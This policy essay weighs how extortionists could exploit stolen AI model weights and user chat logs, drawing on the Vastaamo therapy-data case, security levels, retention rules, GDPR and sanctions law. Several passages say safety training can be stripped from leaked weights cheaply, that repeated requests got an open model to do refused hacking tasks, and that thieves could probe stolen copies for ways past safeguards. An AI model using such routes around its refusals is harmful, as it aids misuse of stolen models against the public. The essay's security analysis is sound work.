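Companies have good reasons to say first what is safe. Customers want to know first whether a breach affects them, and a company can often rule out an intrusion into a separate system before it has worked out which files someone copied from another. But if a company reassures customers too early and the extortionist's next sample contradicts it, the extortionist becomes more credible than before and the company less so, which can make even a small release effective.

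An accurate statement can also leave out what customers need to know. Mistral's September denial of a new intrusion was probably true, but customers whose names or projects were in the repositories stolen in May would have wanted to know whether the code on sale came from that theft.

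## How a threat to publish model weights differs

The thieves who extorted AI companies in 2026 had source code, messages and contractors' data, much like the files extortionists take from other businesses. Model weights are different because they work only together, so publishing some of them does little damage, whereas a single record from a clinic's database can do harm on its own. Weights also tend to lose value within months, and a foreign government might offer more for them than the lab would pay for silence.

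### Why part of a model is worth so little

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through dozens of layers in a fixed order. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and sends the result to the next. If half the layers are missing, the remaining layers receive numbers unlike any they received in training, and the model produces gibberish. Someone who downloads half of the weights therefore gets much less than half of the model's capability.

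Let x be the share of the stolen data that an extortionist has published, and L the total harm from publishing all of it. With patient records, the harm done so far is roughly xL. With model weights, it stays near zero for most of the release and then jumps. One formula with that shape is:

x²⁰L

The exponent of 20, which puts most of the harm in the last tenth of the file, is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real curve.

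| Share published | Harm done, patient records | Harm done, model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% of L | almost nothing |
| 50% | 50% of L | almost nothing |
| 75% | 75% of L | 0.3% of L |
| 90% | 90% of L | 12% of L |
| 95% | 95% of L | 36% of L |
| 100% | all of L | all of L |

The real curve may rise earlier than this. Researchers have found that working models still answer tolerably after some of their middle layers are removed, especially with a little retraining. A well-equipped group with 95% of a model could probably rebuild the rest for far less than the cost of training a new one. Cyberleek could publish almost all of Grand Theft Auto VI and keep some leverage by withholding one file, but an extortionist who tried this with model weights could not be sure that the missing part could not be rebuilt.

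Releasing stolen data in instalments works because each batch hurts the victim and so shows that the extortionist is willing to do harm. On the flat stretch of the curve, he could publish half of a weight file and keep nearly all his leverage, but publishing harmless pieces shows much less willingness to do harm. The step that would really hurt the lab comes at the end, and by taking it he gives up what he is selling. That leaves him with one large threat, the kind that Schelling thought hard to believe. If the lab puts the chance of full publication at 50% and the early pieces don't change its mind, the pressure to pay stays at about 50% of L, whereas it climbed to 97% in the earlier example with Vastaamo's records.

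An extortionist who wanted to release something in stages would do better with the lab's other files. Even a small batch of source code or internal messages is readable and can embarrass the lab or help its rivals. He could also publish a smaller model. Labs usually build models in several sizes, as Meta did with LLaMA, and each size works without the others. Publishing the smallest would prove that he was willing to release a complete model while he kept the most valuable one.

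An extortionist could also run the stolen model himself and let strangers use it for a few hours at a time. He could stop this if the lab paid, whereas he couldn't undo publication. But he would need expensive machines, and the police could try to trace their location and the rental payments.

### How an extortionist could prove possession

The lab still has the original weights, so it can check a claim of theft without anyone publishing anything. It can ask the extortionist for the numbers stored at 1,000 positions in the file that it picks at random. The answer is about two kilobytes and useless to anyone else. Someone with only 99% of the file would pass about once in 23,000 attempts. Completeness matters more here than with patient records, because a thief with half of a clinic's database can still do a great deal of harm.

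Another test uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a whole file and changes if any part of the file changes. A hash that the extortionist sends unprompted is weak evidence, since he might have found it in a log without having the weights. The lab can rule this out by sending him a new random number to include in the calculation. He can then produce the right code only if he, or someone working with him, has the complete file.

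Samples of the model's answers are much weaker evidence that an extortionist has the weights. If the lab sells access to the model, he can query the lab's service and claim the replies came from his copy. A lab can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, which helps the lab recognise a stolen copy that someone has put online. But in a private negotiation, an extortionist could forward the phrase to the lab's service and pass on the response.

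Outsiders have no original to compare stolen weights with. A Vastaamo patient could recognise their own therapy notes, but a journalist who received a few thousand weights could not tell them from random numbers. An extortionist would therefore find it harder to use public pressure without releasing a working model. Even after the Miqu leak, when anyone could run the model, confirmation of its origin came from Mistral's chief executive.

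An extortionist could also be mistaken about what he has. In October 2024, Anthropic said it was planning security measures that included fake model weights, which serve as bait to reveal intruders. A thief who took such a decoy might believe his own threat, but the lab would learn from the random-position test that it was empty. He could check the weights by running the model first, but for a large model that takes specialised hardware.

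### The lab's loss and the public's

A leak of model weights would cost the lab money. Some customers might move to cheaper services running the leaked copy, although large companies would probably avoid the legal risk. Rivals could study the model's design. Attackers could search their own copy for ways around its safeguards and then try them on the lab's live service.

Publishing the weights could harm the public in a different way, because the lab's control over how people use its model depends on keeping the weights private. The main safeguard left in a published copy is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's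 hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply just by repeating the request a few times.

Jeffrey Ladish runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and formerly worked on security at Anthropic. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars (Ladish, 2024). Safety training offers little protection against a thief, who can undo it with further training.

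The payment inequality includes only the losses the lab expects to bear. Suppose a leak would cost a lab $500 million in business and do $2 billion of harm to other people, and the lab expects to pay for a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and fines. Its L is then $700 million. If paying lowers the chance of publication by ten percentage points, as Resilience's figures suggest for ordinary data, the lab should pay at most $70 million. Including all the harm to other people would raise the limit to $250 million, though the public would also have to count the crimes the payment would finance.

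Vastaamo's extortionist could write directly to the patients, but nobody knows in advance whom a leaked model would harm. A hospital attacked with the help of a stolen model may never find out that the model was used. Only governments could plausibly act for these people before the harm occurs. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

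### What it takes to run a stolen frontier model

According to RAND (2024), a thief needs the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) and enough computing power to run the model, as well as the weights. Many of a lab's engineers know the architecture, and a thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

Labs rarely disclose the size of their best closed models, but large open-weight models give a rough idea. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes. A top AI chip of the generation that went on sale in 2025 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 20 chips. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces the number to five, with some loss of quality. Both figures are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing.

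Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. At an assumed $40,000 each, the 20 chips would cost $800,000, not including servers and cooling. That is too much for most hobbyists but not for a group that collects ransoms in the millions, and renting the machines would cost far less at first. Most users would not need any hardware, because one company that ran the stolen model in a country that tolerated it could sell access to customers anywhere.

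In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from published weights if governments apply them at the right points. Chip sales and rentals are an obvious candidate because so many specialised chips are needed.

The size of the file also affects how fast it could spread. Downloading 5.6 terabytes would take about 107 days at the speed a cybersecurity company got when it downloaded part of the Vastaamo archive, and just over 12 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. With BitTorrent, the extortionist would not have to upload every copy himself. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice or prevent, but the experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought this could stop a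 theft without hampering legitimate work, while others thought it would hamper that work and still not stop a theft.

### Why other buyers weaken a promise to delete

Hardly anyone would have paid more for Vastaamo's database than Vastaamo and its patients. Model weights, however, could be worth more to a government or a rival company than to the developer being extorted. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Spending has grown greatly since then. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes the cost of serving customers.

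A government with few advanced chips has a particular reason to want stolen weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In one sign of such a shortage, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

A thief's promise to delete the weights is less credible if he could sell them to a buyer such as a foreign intelligence service. The service would want to keep the purchase secret, so breaking the promise would not damage his reputation among future victims.

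Preventing publication also keeps the stolen weights valuable to a secret buyer, who would not pay for a file that anyone can download. Suppose publication would cost the lab $1 billion, a secret sale would cost it $400 million, and the extortionist always sells the weights secretly if he doesn't publish them. If paying him lowers the chance of publication by ten percentage points, it raises the chance of a secret sale by the same amount. The payment then reduces the lab's expected loss from publication by $100 million but increases its expected loss from a secret sale by $40 million, so it is worth only $60 million to the lab.

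A secret buyer also makes the threat to publish less believable, because publication would destroy the sale. A lab that refused to pay and saw no leak might wrongly conclude that the extortionist had been bluffing.

Such sales might still be rare. A capable state may prefer to steal the weights itself, because a criminal seller could cheat it or attract the police. A company that can imitate a model through distillation has less need for the original weights. The person making the demand may also not want money. The NotPetya attack of 2017 displayed ransom notes, but paying could not restore the victims' files, and Western governments attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. A state that had copied a lab's weights could likewise send a ransom demand to make the theft look like ordinary crime.

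### How fast the threat loses value

Therapy notes stay sensitive for a lifetime, but a model loses much of its commercial value once people can download an equally good one for free. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long a threat to publish weights stays effective.

Estimates of that lag range from about four months to ten:

- Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its general index of capabilities was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
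- AISI tested hacking ability and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short, specific tasks. On long simulated attacks the lag was closer to seven.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
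- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

Private tests may give the more realistic figure, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

Suppose that publishing a model on its release day would cost the lab $1 billion, and that this cost falls in a straight line to zero as free models catch up. The table's first three columns of figures show the remaining cost for different lags. The last column is based on falling prices instead. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If the income a lab can earn from a model falls at the same rate, so does its loss from a leak.

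| Months after release | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag | Prices falling 47% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 3 | $250 million | $571 million | $700 million | $530 million |
| 6 | nothing | $143 million | $400 million | $281 million |
| 9 | nothing | nothing | $100 million | $149 million |

If the lag is seven months and paying reduces the chance of publication by ten percentage points, the most the lab should pay falls from $100 million on release day to about $14 million six months later.

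Prices could fall faster or slower than the table assumes. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall by 66% a quarter when models first reach a score, and by 32% a quarter two years later. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that posted prices, adjusted for quality, fell much more slowly, by the equivalent of about 52% a year. At that rate, the loss from a leak would still be $694 million after six months. The paper also found that the cost per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text before answering. Zhu's figures are a reason to trust the lag columns more than the price column, since a free equivalent would hurt the lab's sales however prices are measured.

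An extortionist with model weights would want a quick answer, and the lab would gain from every week of negotiation, because the weights lose value as free models catch up. Vastaamo's extortionist could have published 100 records a day for 330 days without running out of sensitive material. Free models would catch up with a stolen model within that time, even if they started ten months behind.

Decay is also the best argument for paying, because even a delay in publication would be valuable. If an extortionist was certain to publish one month after release unless paid, and payment persuaded him to wait until the sixth month, the loss with a seven-month lag would fall from $857 million to $143 million. The lab would get most of what it wanted even though he eventually broke his promise. But he could still secretly sell the weights while they were new.

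If a model is stolen before its release, it takes longer for a free equivalent to appear after the theft. For a model stolen three months before its planned release, no free equivalent would exist for ten months if open-weight models lag closed ones by seven months. Average lags can also mislead when a closed model makes an unusually large advance. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them.

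### Could criminals get the weights in the first place?

Much of the current discussion of weight theft goes back to RAND's 2024 study. The study draws on interviews with security specialists from government, industry and the AI labs. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one. It then defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop.

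| Level | Attackers that the system should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks |
| 2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Level 3 matters most for extortion, because it covers both criminal groups and insiders who might want money. RAND judged level 5 impossible to reach in 2024 and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some believed the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

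Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stronger standard with more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for states. That month it also changed its policy so that the standard did not cover any sophisticated insiders, whereas before it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic could therefore meet the standard without being able to stop a determined employee.

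Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the new version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against everyone up to and including the chief executive, at RAND's level 4. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Level 4 is therefore a recommendation, and six months after the rewrite Anthropic acknowledged that it could not yet stop sophisticated insiders.

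In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both rated at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes these ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at that level. She thinks they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict employees' access, which could slow their research.

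A lab just below level 3 is more exposed to states than to criminals, but a major criminal group or an insider might still steal its weights. Criminals could succeed even against a lab that fully met level 3, because many groups can try. If each serious attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 35 would succeed would be about 50%. Competition discourages labs from spending more on security. Ladish guessed that protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the government should require labs to do more.

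### How much harm would a leak do?

AI risk researchers disagree about whether a leak of frontier weights would be a catastrophe or would add only modestly to existing dangers. RAND took no side, noting a lively debate about how much security different models need, if any.

Ladish expects serious misuse as models improve, including help with biological weapons and hacking. A lab that doubts whether a powerful model will behave as intended can test it, restrict it and proceed slowly, but he worries that people willing to steal a model are probably less careful than average and may be in a hurry to use it before others catch up.

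Others point to models that anyone can already download. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and other extended tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. More worryingly, in an experiment described by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. If a free model can do this, a criminal may gain little from a stolen one that is a few months ahead.

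Defenders of open-weight models add that the same tools help the people under attack. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, finds this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

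Much of the disagreement is about how far the stolen model is ahead of freely available models in abilities useful for causing harm, and how defenders would have used the time before those models caught up. AISI describes this lag as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. A leak would end that period early. The harm would be small if the lead was four months and defenders were not using it, but large if they were in the middle of fixing something important.

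The evidence supports the more relaxed view for an ordinary frontier model that has been on sale for several months, but the more alarmed view for the strongest recent models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to Mehta, US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software that can break certain encryption standards protecting financial systems and sensitive government information. No one has reported an open-weight model that can do the same.

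An extortionist could exploit this dispute without settling it. Anthropic has said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and anyone who stole its weights could quote that statement in a ransom demand. A lab that then played down the danger to weaken the threat would contradict its own reasons for keeping the model closed.

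## When the stolen data is about other people

Users' conversations with an AI model, and any personal information in a lab's training data, are more like Vastaamo's therapy notes than like model weights. A single stolen conversation can hurt the person who wrote it, while an incomplete set of weights is nearly useless. An extortionist can publish the personal data in small batches and, if the lab refuses to pay, demand money from users one by one, as Vastaamo's extortionist did with patients.

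The harm varies from person to person. *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon* (Piiroinen, 2026) reports that Vastaamo's victims can receive 1,000 to 2,000 euros for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their therapy data was. That range comes from rulings by Finland's Insurance Court, which hears appeals over state compensation for crime victims. The court raised the awards of 11 victims in June, according to Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026).

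Approaching people individually takes an extortionist little effort. One Vastaamo patient told The Record that she got two demands an hour apart, and neither showed any sign that the sender had read her notes. The Vastaamo extortionist received about one payment for every 1,400 addresses he wrote to. If the same share of 10 million AI users each paid 200 euros, an extortionist would collect about 1.4 million euros. An extortionist could also use an AI model to find the most sensitive conversations, whereas the one in the Vastaamo case had to search for fragments of words.

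### How private the conversations are

Studies of ChatGPT logs have found personal information in a large minority of conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used an automatic classifier on 179,057 conversations and found explicit personal health information in 21%. It rated 3.6% of all the conversations as high or extreme risk because people had revealed details such as a stigmatised condition or which hospital they attended. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found some personal data in 35% of its participants' conversations, and in more than half of those about mental health. People disclosed more when they treated ChatGPT as a companion.

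Some users tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone they know. A student quoted in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had typed fears that would be "hard for me to even share with a close friend". ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

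Most people do not use ChatGPT as a therapist. The United Nations University cites a study in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. But people were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is about 48 million a day. Vastaamo's patients made about 600,000 visits in the company's history. A typical AI conversation is much less sensitive than a therapy session, but a large lab may hold a far larger number of sensitive conversations than any clinic.

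A chat log contains everything the user typed, whereas a therapist's notes summarise a session, but a reader can't be sure that what the user typed is true. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) notes that a first-person statement in a riddle is not a personal disclosure, and that describing fear does not establish a diagnosis. Unlike a therapy patient, a user could plausibly say that an embarrassing conversation was research for a novel.

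Both kinds of record also expose people who never dealt with the company. *Cybersecurity*, a 2023 paper on digital mental health, gives the example of abusers whom patients name in therapy. Chatbot users write about partners, children and colleagues, and if those conversations are stolen, the lab usually has no way to contact the people mentioned.

### How long labs keep conversations

The three largest American developers publish retention rules for their consumer services. The table draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

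| | If the user does nothing | If the user deletes a chat | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps saved chats indefinitely | Erases it within 30 days | Chats already separated from the account; security and legal needs |
| Anthropic | Sets no fixed limit | Erases it within 30 days | Up to 5 years for training data, with the user's permission; up to 2 years for chats flagged as breaking its rules |
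| Google | Deletes chats after 18 months | Removes it from the account | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |

Anthropic and Google remove the link to the user's account from the training data and reviewed chats they keep for years. This makes it harder for an extortionist to find out whom to contact, but the text can still do harm. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* flagged about 429,000 of 1.24 million user messages as personal disclosures, and classed only 2% of those as personal identifiers. Removing names and account numbers would therefore leave most of the personal content.

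A company may also have to keep chats that its users have deleted. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve them as possible evidence in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times. The order stopped applying to new chats on 26 September. A month later, OpenAI was still holding some data from April to September, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The company keeps this data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team can open. The data would be an unusually good target for an extortionist because it includes conversations that people had tried to delete.

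### Whom a company must tell, and when

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies two separate duties after a breach of personal data, which Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kortesuo (2024), in *Crisis Communication in the Face of Data Breaches*, explain:

- Article 33 requires a company to tell the national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier that handles data for another company must also tell that company.
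- Article 34 requires a company to tell the affected people "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high. It sets no number of hours, but the authority can order a company that has not told people to do so.

The message to affected people must describe the likely consequences in plain language and name someone they can contact. The theft of health data usually counts as a high risk, and the theft of national identity numbers probably does too. A lab that lost a large set of identifiable conversations would almost certainly have to tell its European users.

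Paying an extortionist does not remove these duties. Article 34 excuses a company from telling people if it has since taken measures that ensure the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. A company that paid to have the data deleted might claim this exception, but it could not show that the thief had kept no copy.

Vastaamo told the regulator about the extortion in September 2020, within days of the first email. Its patients learned of it in late October, when the extortionist was already going public. The regulator's main complaint concerned the attack of March 2019. Finland's Deputy Data Protection Ombudsman, relying on a technical investigation by the security company Nixu, concluded that Vastaamo must have known that month that patient data had disappeared and that an attacker might have it. According to a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, the regulator's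 sanctions board considered Vastaamo's silence intentional and fined the company 608,000 euros.

Conformally, which republishes entries from a database of GDPR fines, divides the fine into 145,600 euros for not telling the regulator, the same again for not telling patients, and 316,800 euros for poor security, so nearly half was for late notice. The fine was 4.16% of Vastaamo's turnover in 2020 and the largest GDPR fine in Finland at the time, according to *GDPR enforcement in Finland* (2022) by the law firm Roschier. Roschier also reports that a private equity investor bought a majority of Vastaamo while the breach was still secret and later demanded that the deal be cancelled. The regulator treated financial benefit from breaking the rules as an aggravating factor. The case was under appeal in January 2022.

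A company can warn people properly only if it knows whose data it has lost. Vastaamo kept such poor logs that the regulator's investigators could not tell exactly when the break-in happened, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. Ruohonen and his co-authors describe a similar problem in a 2024 breach at the city of Helsinki. The intruder reached a network drive holding more than ten million documents, and the city could not notify people individually because it could not work out whose personal data had been taken.

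In an August 2026 television interview, Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the EU's Court of Justice, argued that victims should not have to ask what thieves took. She was talking about an attack on Latvia's road traffic agency that exposed the data of 1.2 million people. Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026) reports that she also thought they deserved compensation even before anyone misused their data. Her comments are not a ruling, but a lab with many European users should expect compensation claims.

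### What Vastaamo's patients needed

Patients needed to know early whether the theft affected them personally. One woman told The Record she was not worried when Vastaamo notified her on 22 October, because she assumed the breach had not affected her. She learned that it had from the extortionist. A lab that writes to its users should therefore tell them which of their conversations were stolen, or that it doesn't know.

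The victims also needed someone to talk to. Leena-Kaisa Åberg, the director of Victim Support Finland, told a parliamentary committee that calls and chats had reached ten times their normal number. Åberg (2020), in *Vastaamo-tietomurto*, counted 1,223 between 22 and 28 October. The service thought that publishing 30 questions and answers had helped reduce the number. A lawyer for the victims later said that relatives of some patients had told her firm of suicides after the leak, according to Dissent (2024), in *Vastaamo victims’ lawyer*. No court has established that the leak caused the suicides. Still, a lab whose users include people in crisis should arrange psychological support before it warns them about a leak.

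To protect themselves against identity theft, patients had to apply separately for a block on credit in their name, a block on registering them in company records, and protection against a false change of address. Åberg called this an unreasonable burden on people already under pressure. She asked for a single authority to handle all the blocks and for an easier way to change identity numbers.

Finnish authorities built a single website for the victims over the weekend of 24 October. Traficom's *All possible measures should be taken to protect victims* lists ten organisations whose contact details were on the site, including the police, the Red Cross and a church helpline. Vastaamo also helped victims, but its help was late and insufficient. Ruohonen and his co-authors criticise the company for offering no solid advice of its own and leaving this work to the state and volunteers. The regulator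 was less critical and credited the company with a crisis line, free appointments with psychiatrists and guidance on its website.

The official advice to individuals was not to pay. Suomi.fi's *Prevent harmful use of the data*, a government guide, tells people not to reply to a blackmailer, to keep the original message for the police, and to report the crime. It says paying will not prevent publication. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that it may not, but the advice was still sound. If publication does 1,000 to 2,000 euros of harm, as the compensation awards roughly suggest, and paying cuts the risk of publication by ten percentage points, then paying is worth 100 to 200 euros to the victim. The extortionist demanded 200 euros on the first day and 500 after that.

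Many Vastaamo patients had never seen their therapists' notes, so they could not easily judge how much they had to fear. Victim Support Finland's *A data breach is always a shock, but help is available* suggested asking Vastaamo for a copy of the notes. AI users can reread their saved chats but not the ones they have deleted, so a lab should offer to show them any deleted chats that a thief may have taken.

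Even a tool that lets people check whether a breach includes their data can expose them. Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can look up their email address in known breaches, reveals whether an address is in the *Vastaamo Data Breach* only to someone who controls that address. Otherwise an employer could use the site to find out who had been in therapy.

A lab can also get copies of stolen conversations taken down more easily than its users can. It can search for copies and send removal requests on everyone's behalf, so users don't each have to look for their own conversations. Ordinary websites and search engines will often comply, but a hidden site run by criminals probably won't.

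### Does refusing to pay sacrifice the users?

A company that refuses to pay risks exposing other people's secrets. This objection to refusing looks strong in the Vastaamo case. The extortionist first asked for about 366,000 euros. If publication did 1,000 to 2,000 euros of harm to each of 33,000 patients, the total harm was 33 to 66 million euros. Reducing the chance of publication by roughly one percentage point would then have been worth the first demand to the patients, even if it was not worth it to the company.

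The calculation overstates the benefit of paying. The compensation is for the whole crime, including the distress of learning that a stranger had the notes, and no payment could have undone the theft. The ten-point reduction in risk suggested by Resilience's figures is also uncertain. And if extortionists had known that companies would pay according to the harm to their customers, they would have asked for more than 366,000 euros and stolen such data more often.

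A payment can also harm users if the company trusts the thief's promise to delete the data, as PowerSchool seems to have done. Users need the same warnings and fraud protection whether or not anyone has paid, because copies of their data may still exist, and a company that believes the data is gone is less likely to provide them.

This answers the charge that refusing to pay abandons users, but only if the company warns and helps them at once. Even then, some users are worse off, because in some cases the extortionist would have kept his word if paid, and the refusal mainly protects future victims. A lab that commits to not paying should admit this and set aside money to help the users harmed by its refusal.

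### Files that endanger people they do not name

Some of a lab's training and test data could be used to hurt people with no connection to the company. A lab that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon may keep expert answers and the model's most dangerous replies. It may also have details of unpatched software flaws. An extortionist could publish such material in batches, because a single item can be dangerous on its own. But he could not contact the people at risk, since nobody knows who they are.

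Articles 33 and 34 do not cover this material unless it includes personal data, and a detailed public warning could tell criminals what to look for. The lab should instead warn whoever can reduce the danger. For a software flaw, that means the software's maker and the national cybersecurity agency. Once users have installed a fix, the stolen description is much less useful to criminals, so a quick warning may do more good than paying a ransom. Weapon instructions have no such fix, and the lab would need to involve the government before the extortionist's first deadline. The lab should also treat a proof sample of this material as a dangerous release.

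Publishing some conversations could both expose the user and endanger strangers, such as when the model helps a user with a weapon. Anthropic's rules allow it to keep flagged chats for up to two years, so a thief might find many such conversations in one place. If they were stolen, the lab would have to warn the authorities about the content and might also have to notify the user.

### What keeping less data would change

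Deleting conversations sooner reduces what a thief can take, without anyone having to trust the thief. If people chat at a steady rate, a lab that deletes everything after three months holds a sixth as much as one that deletes after 18 months. If usage doubles every year, it holds about a quarter as much, because more of the data is recent. The number of people exposed would fall less than the amount of text, since regular users would still have recent chats on file. Those chats could still be sensitive, because *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* found that people go on revealing personal information in later conversations.

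Vastaamo had less choice about keeping data, because Finnish law makes clinics keep patient records for decades. An AI lab usually has no such obligation unless a court imposes one, and it can avoid storing some data at all. OpenAI says it never logs the prompts and answers of business customers who have a zero-retention agreement, which is why the 2025 court order did not affect them. An intruder would find no archive of those conversations to copy, but could still try to intercept them as they happened.

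Labs keep conversations because users like returning to them, developers train new models on them, and investigators may need them to trace misuse. In 2025 Anthropic extended its retention period to five years for users who allow training. A lab could still treat these purposes separately, for example by keeping flagged chats for its investigators and automatically deleting ordinary ones unless the user asks to save them.

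Leaving deletion entirely to users may also be legally risky in Europe. Finland's regulator fined an online retailer 856,000 euros for failing to set a storage period for customer accounts, according to PogoWasRight. The retailer had argued that customers decided how long it kept their data because they could ask it to close their accounts. A lab has a better argument, because a saved chat history is part of the service. Still, the fine was larger than the one Vastaamo received for losing its patients' records and concealing the loss.

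## What the law forbids and requires

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain generally forbids private companies from paying extortionists. But paying someone under sanctions is illegal, and a victim can't easily rule that out when the thief is anonymous. California and New York require a lab to report the theft of its weights only after the theft has hurt someone. Courts can help a lab keep stolen weights off legitimate websites, but they can do little about criminals who already have copies.

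### When a payment is illegal

American sanctions forbid US companies to send money, directly or through others, to anyone on a government blacklist. The list includes ransomware developers, a cryptocurrency exchange that handled their money, and the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021), from OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, explains that liability is strict, meaning a company can owe a civil penalty even if it had no way of knowing whom it was paying.

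The maximum civil penalty for a payment that violates sanctions is twice the amount paid or, in 2025, a little under $380,000, whichever is larger. A lab that paid $5 million to someone who turned out to be under sanctions could therefore owe another $10 million. In 2024 Congress extended the time limit for bringing such cases from five years to ten. The blacklist also changes. For example, the Treasury added LockBit's leader in May 2024, after years in which advisers had recommended paying the group.

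A company can apply for a licence to pay someone on the list, but OFAC refuses by default. It treats a prompt, complete report to law enforcement as a significant reason for leniency, and is then more likely to close a case with a private letter than a public fine. A lab that wants to keep the option of paying therefore has good reason to call the FBI first. Insurers, negotiators and banks can also be liable for helping with a payment, so the lab may find nobody willing to process it.

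Frontier labs probably face a higher sanctions risk than most extortion victims. Their weights attract state hackers, and a demand that looks like ordinary crime could come from North Korea.

Some governments, including those of North Carolina and Florida, forbid public bodies to pay ransoms. Florida's law covers demands for payment to prevent the publication of data, while North Carolina's applies to attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it. North Carolina's ban therefore does not seem to cover an agency threatened only with the publication of stolen files.

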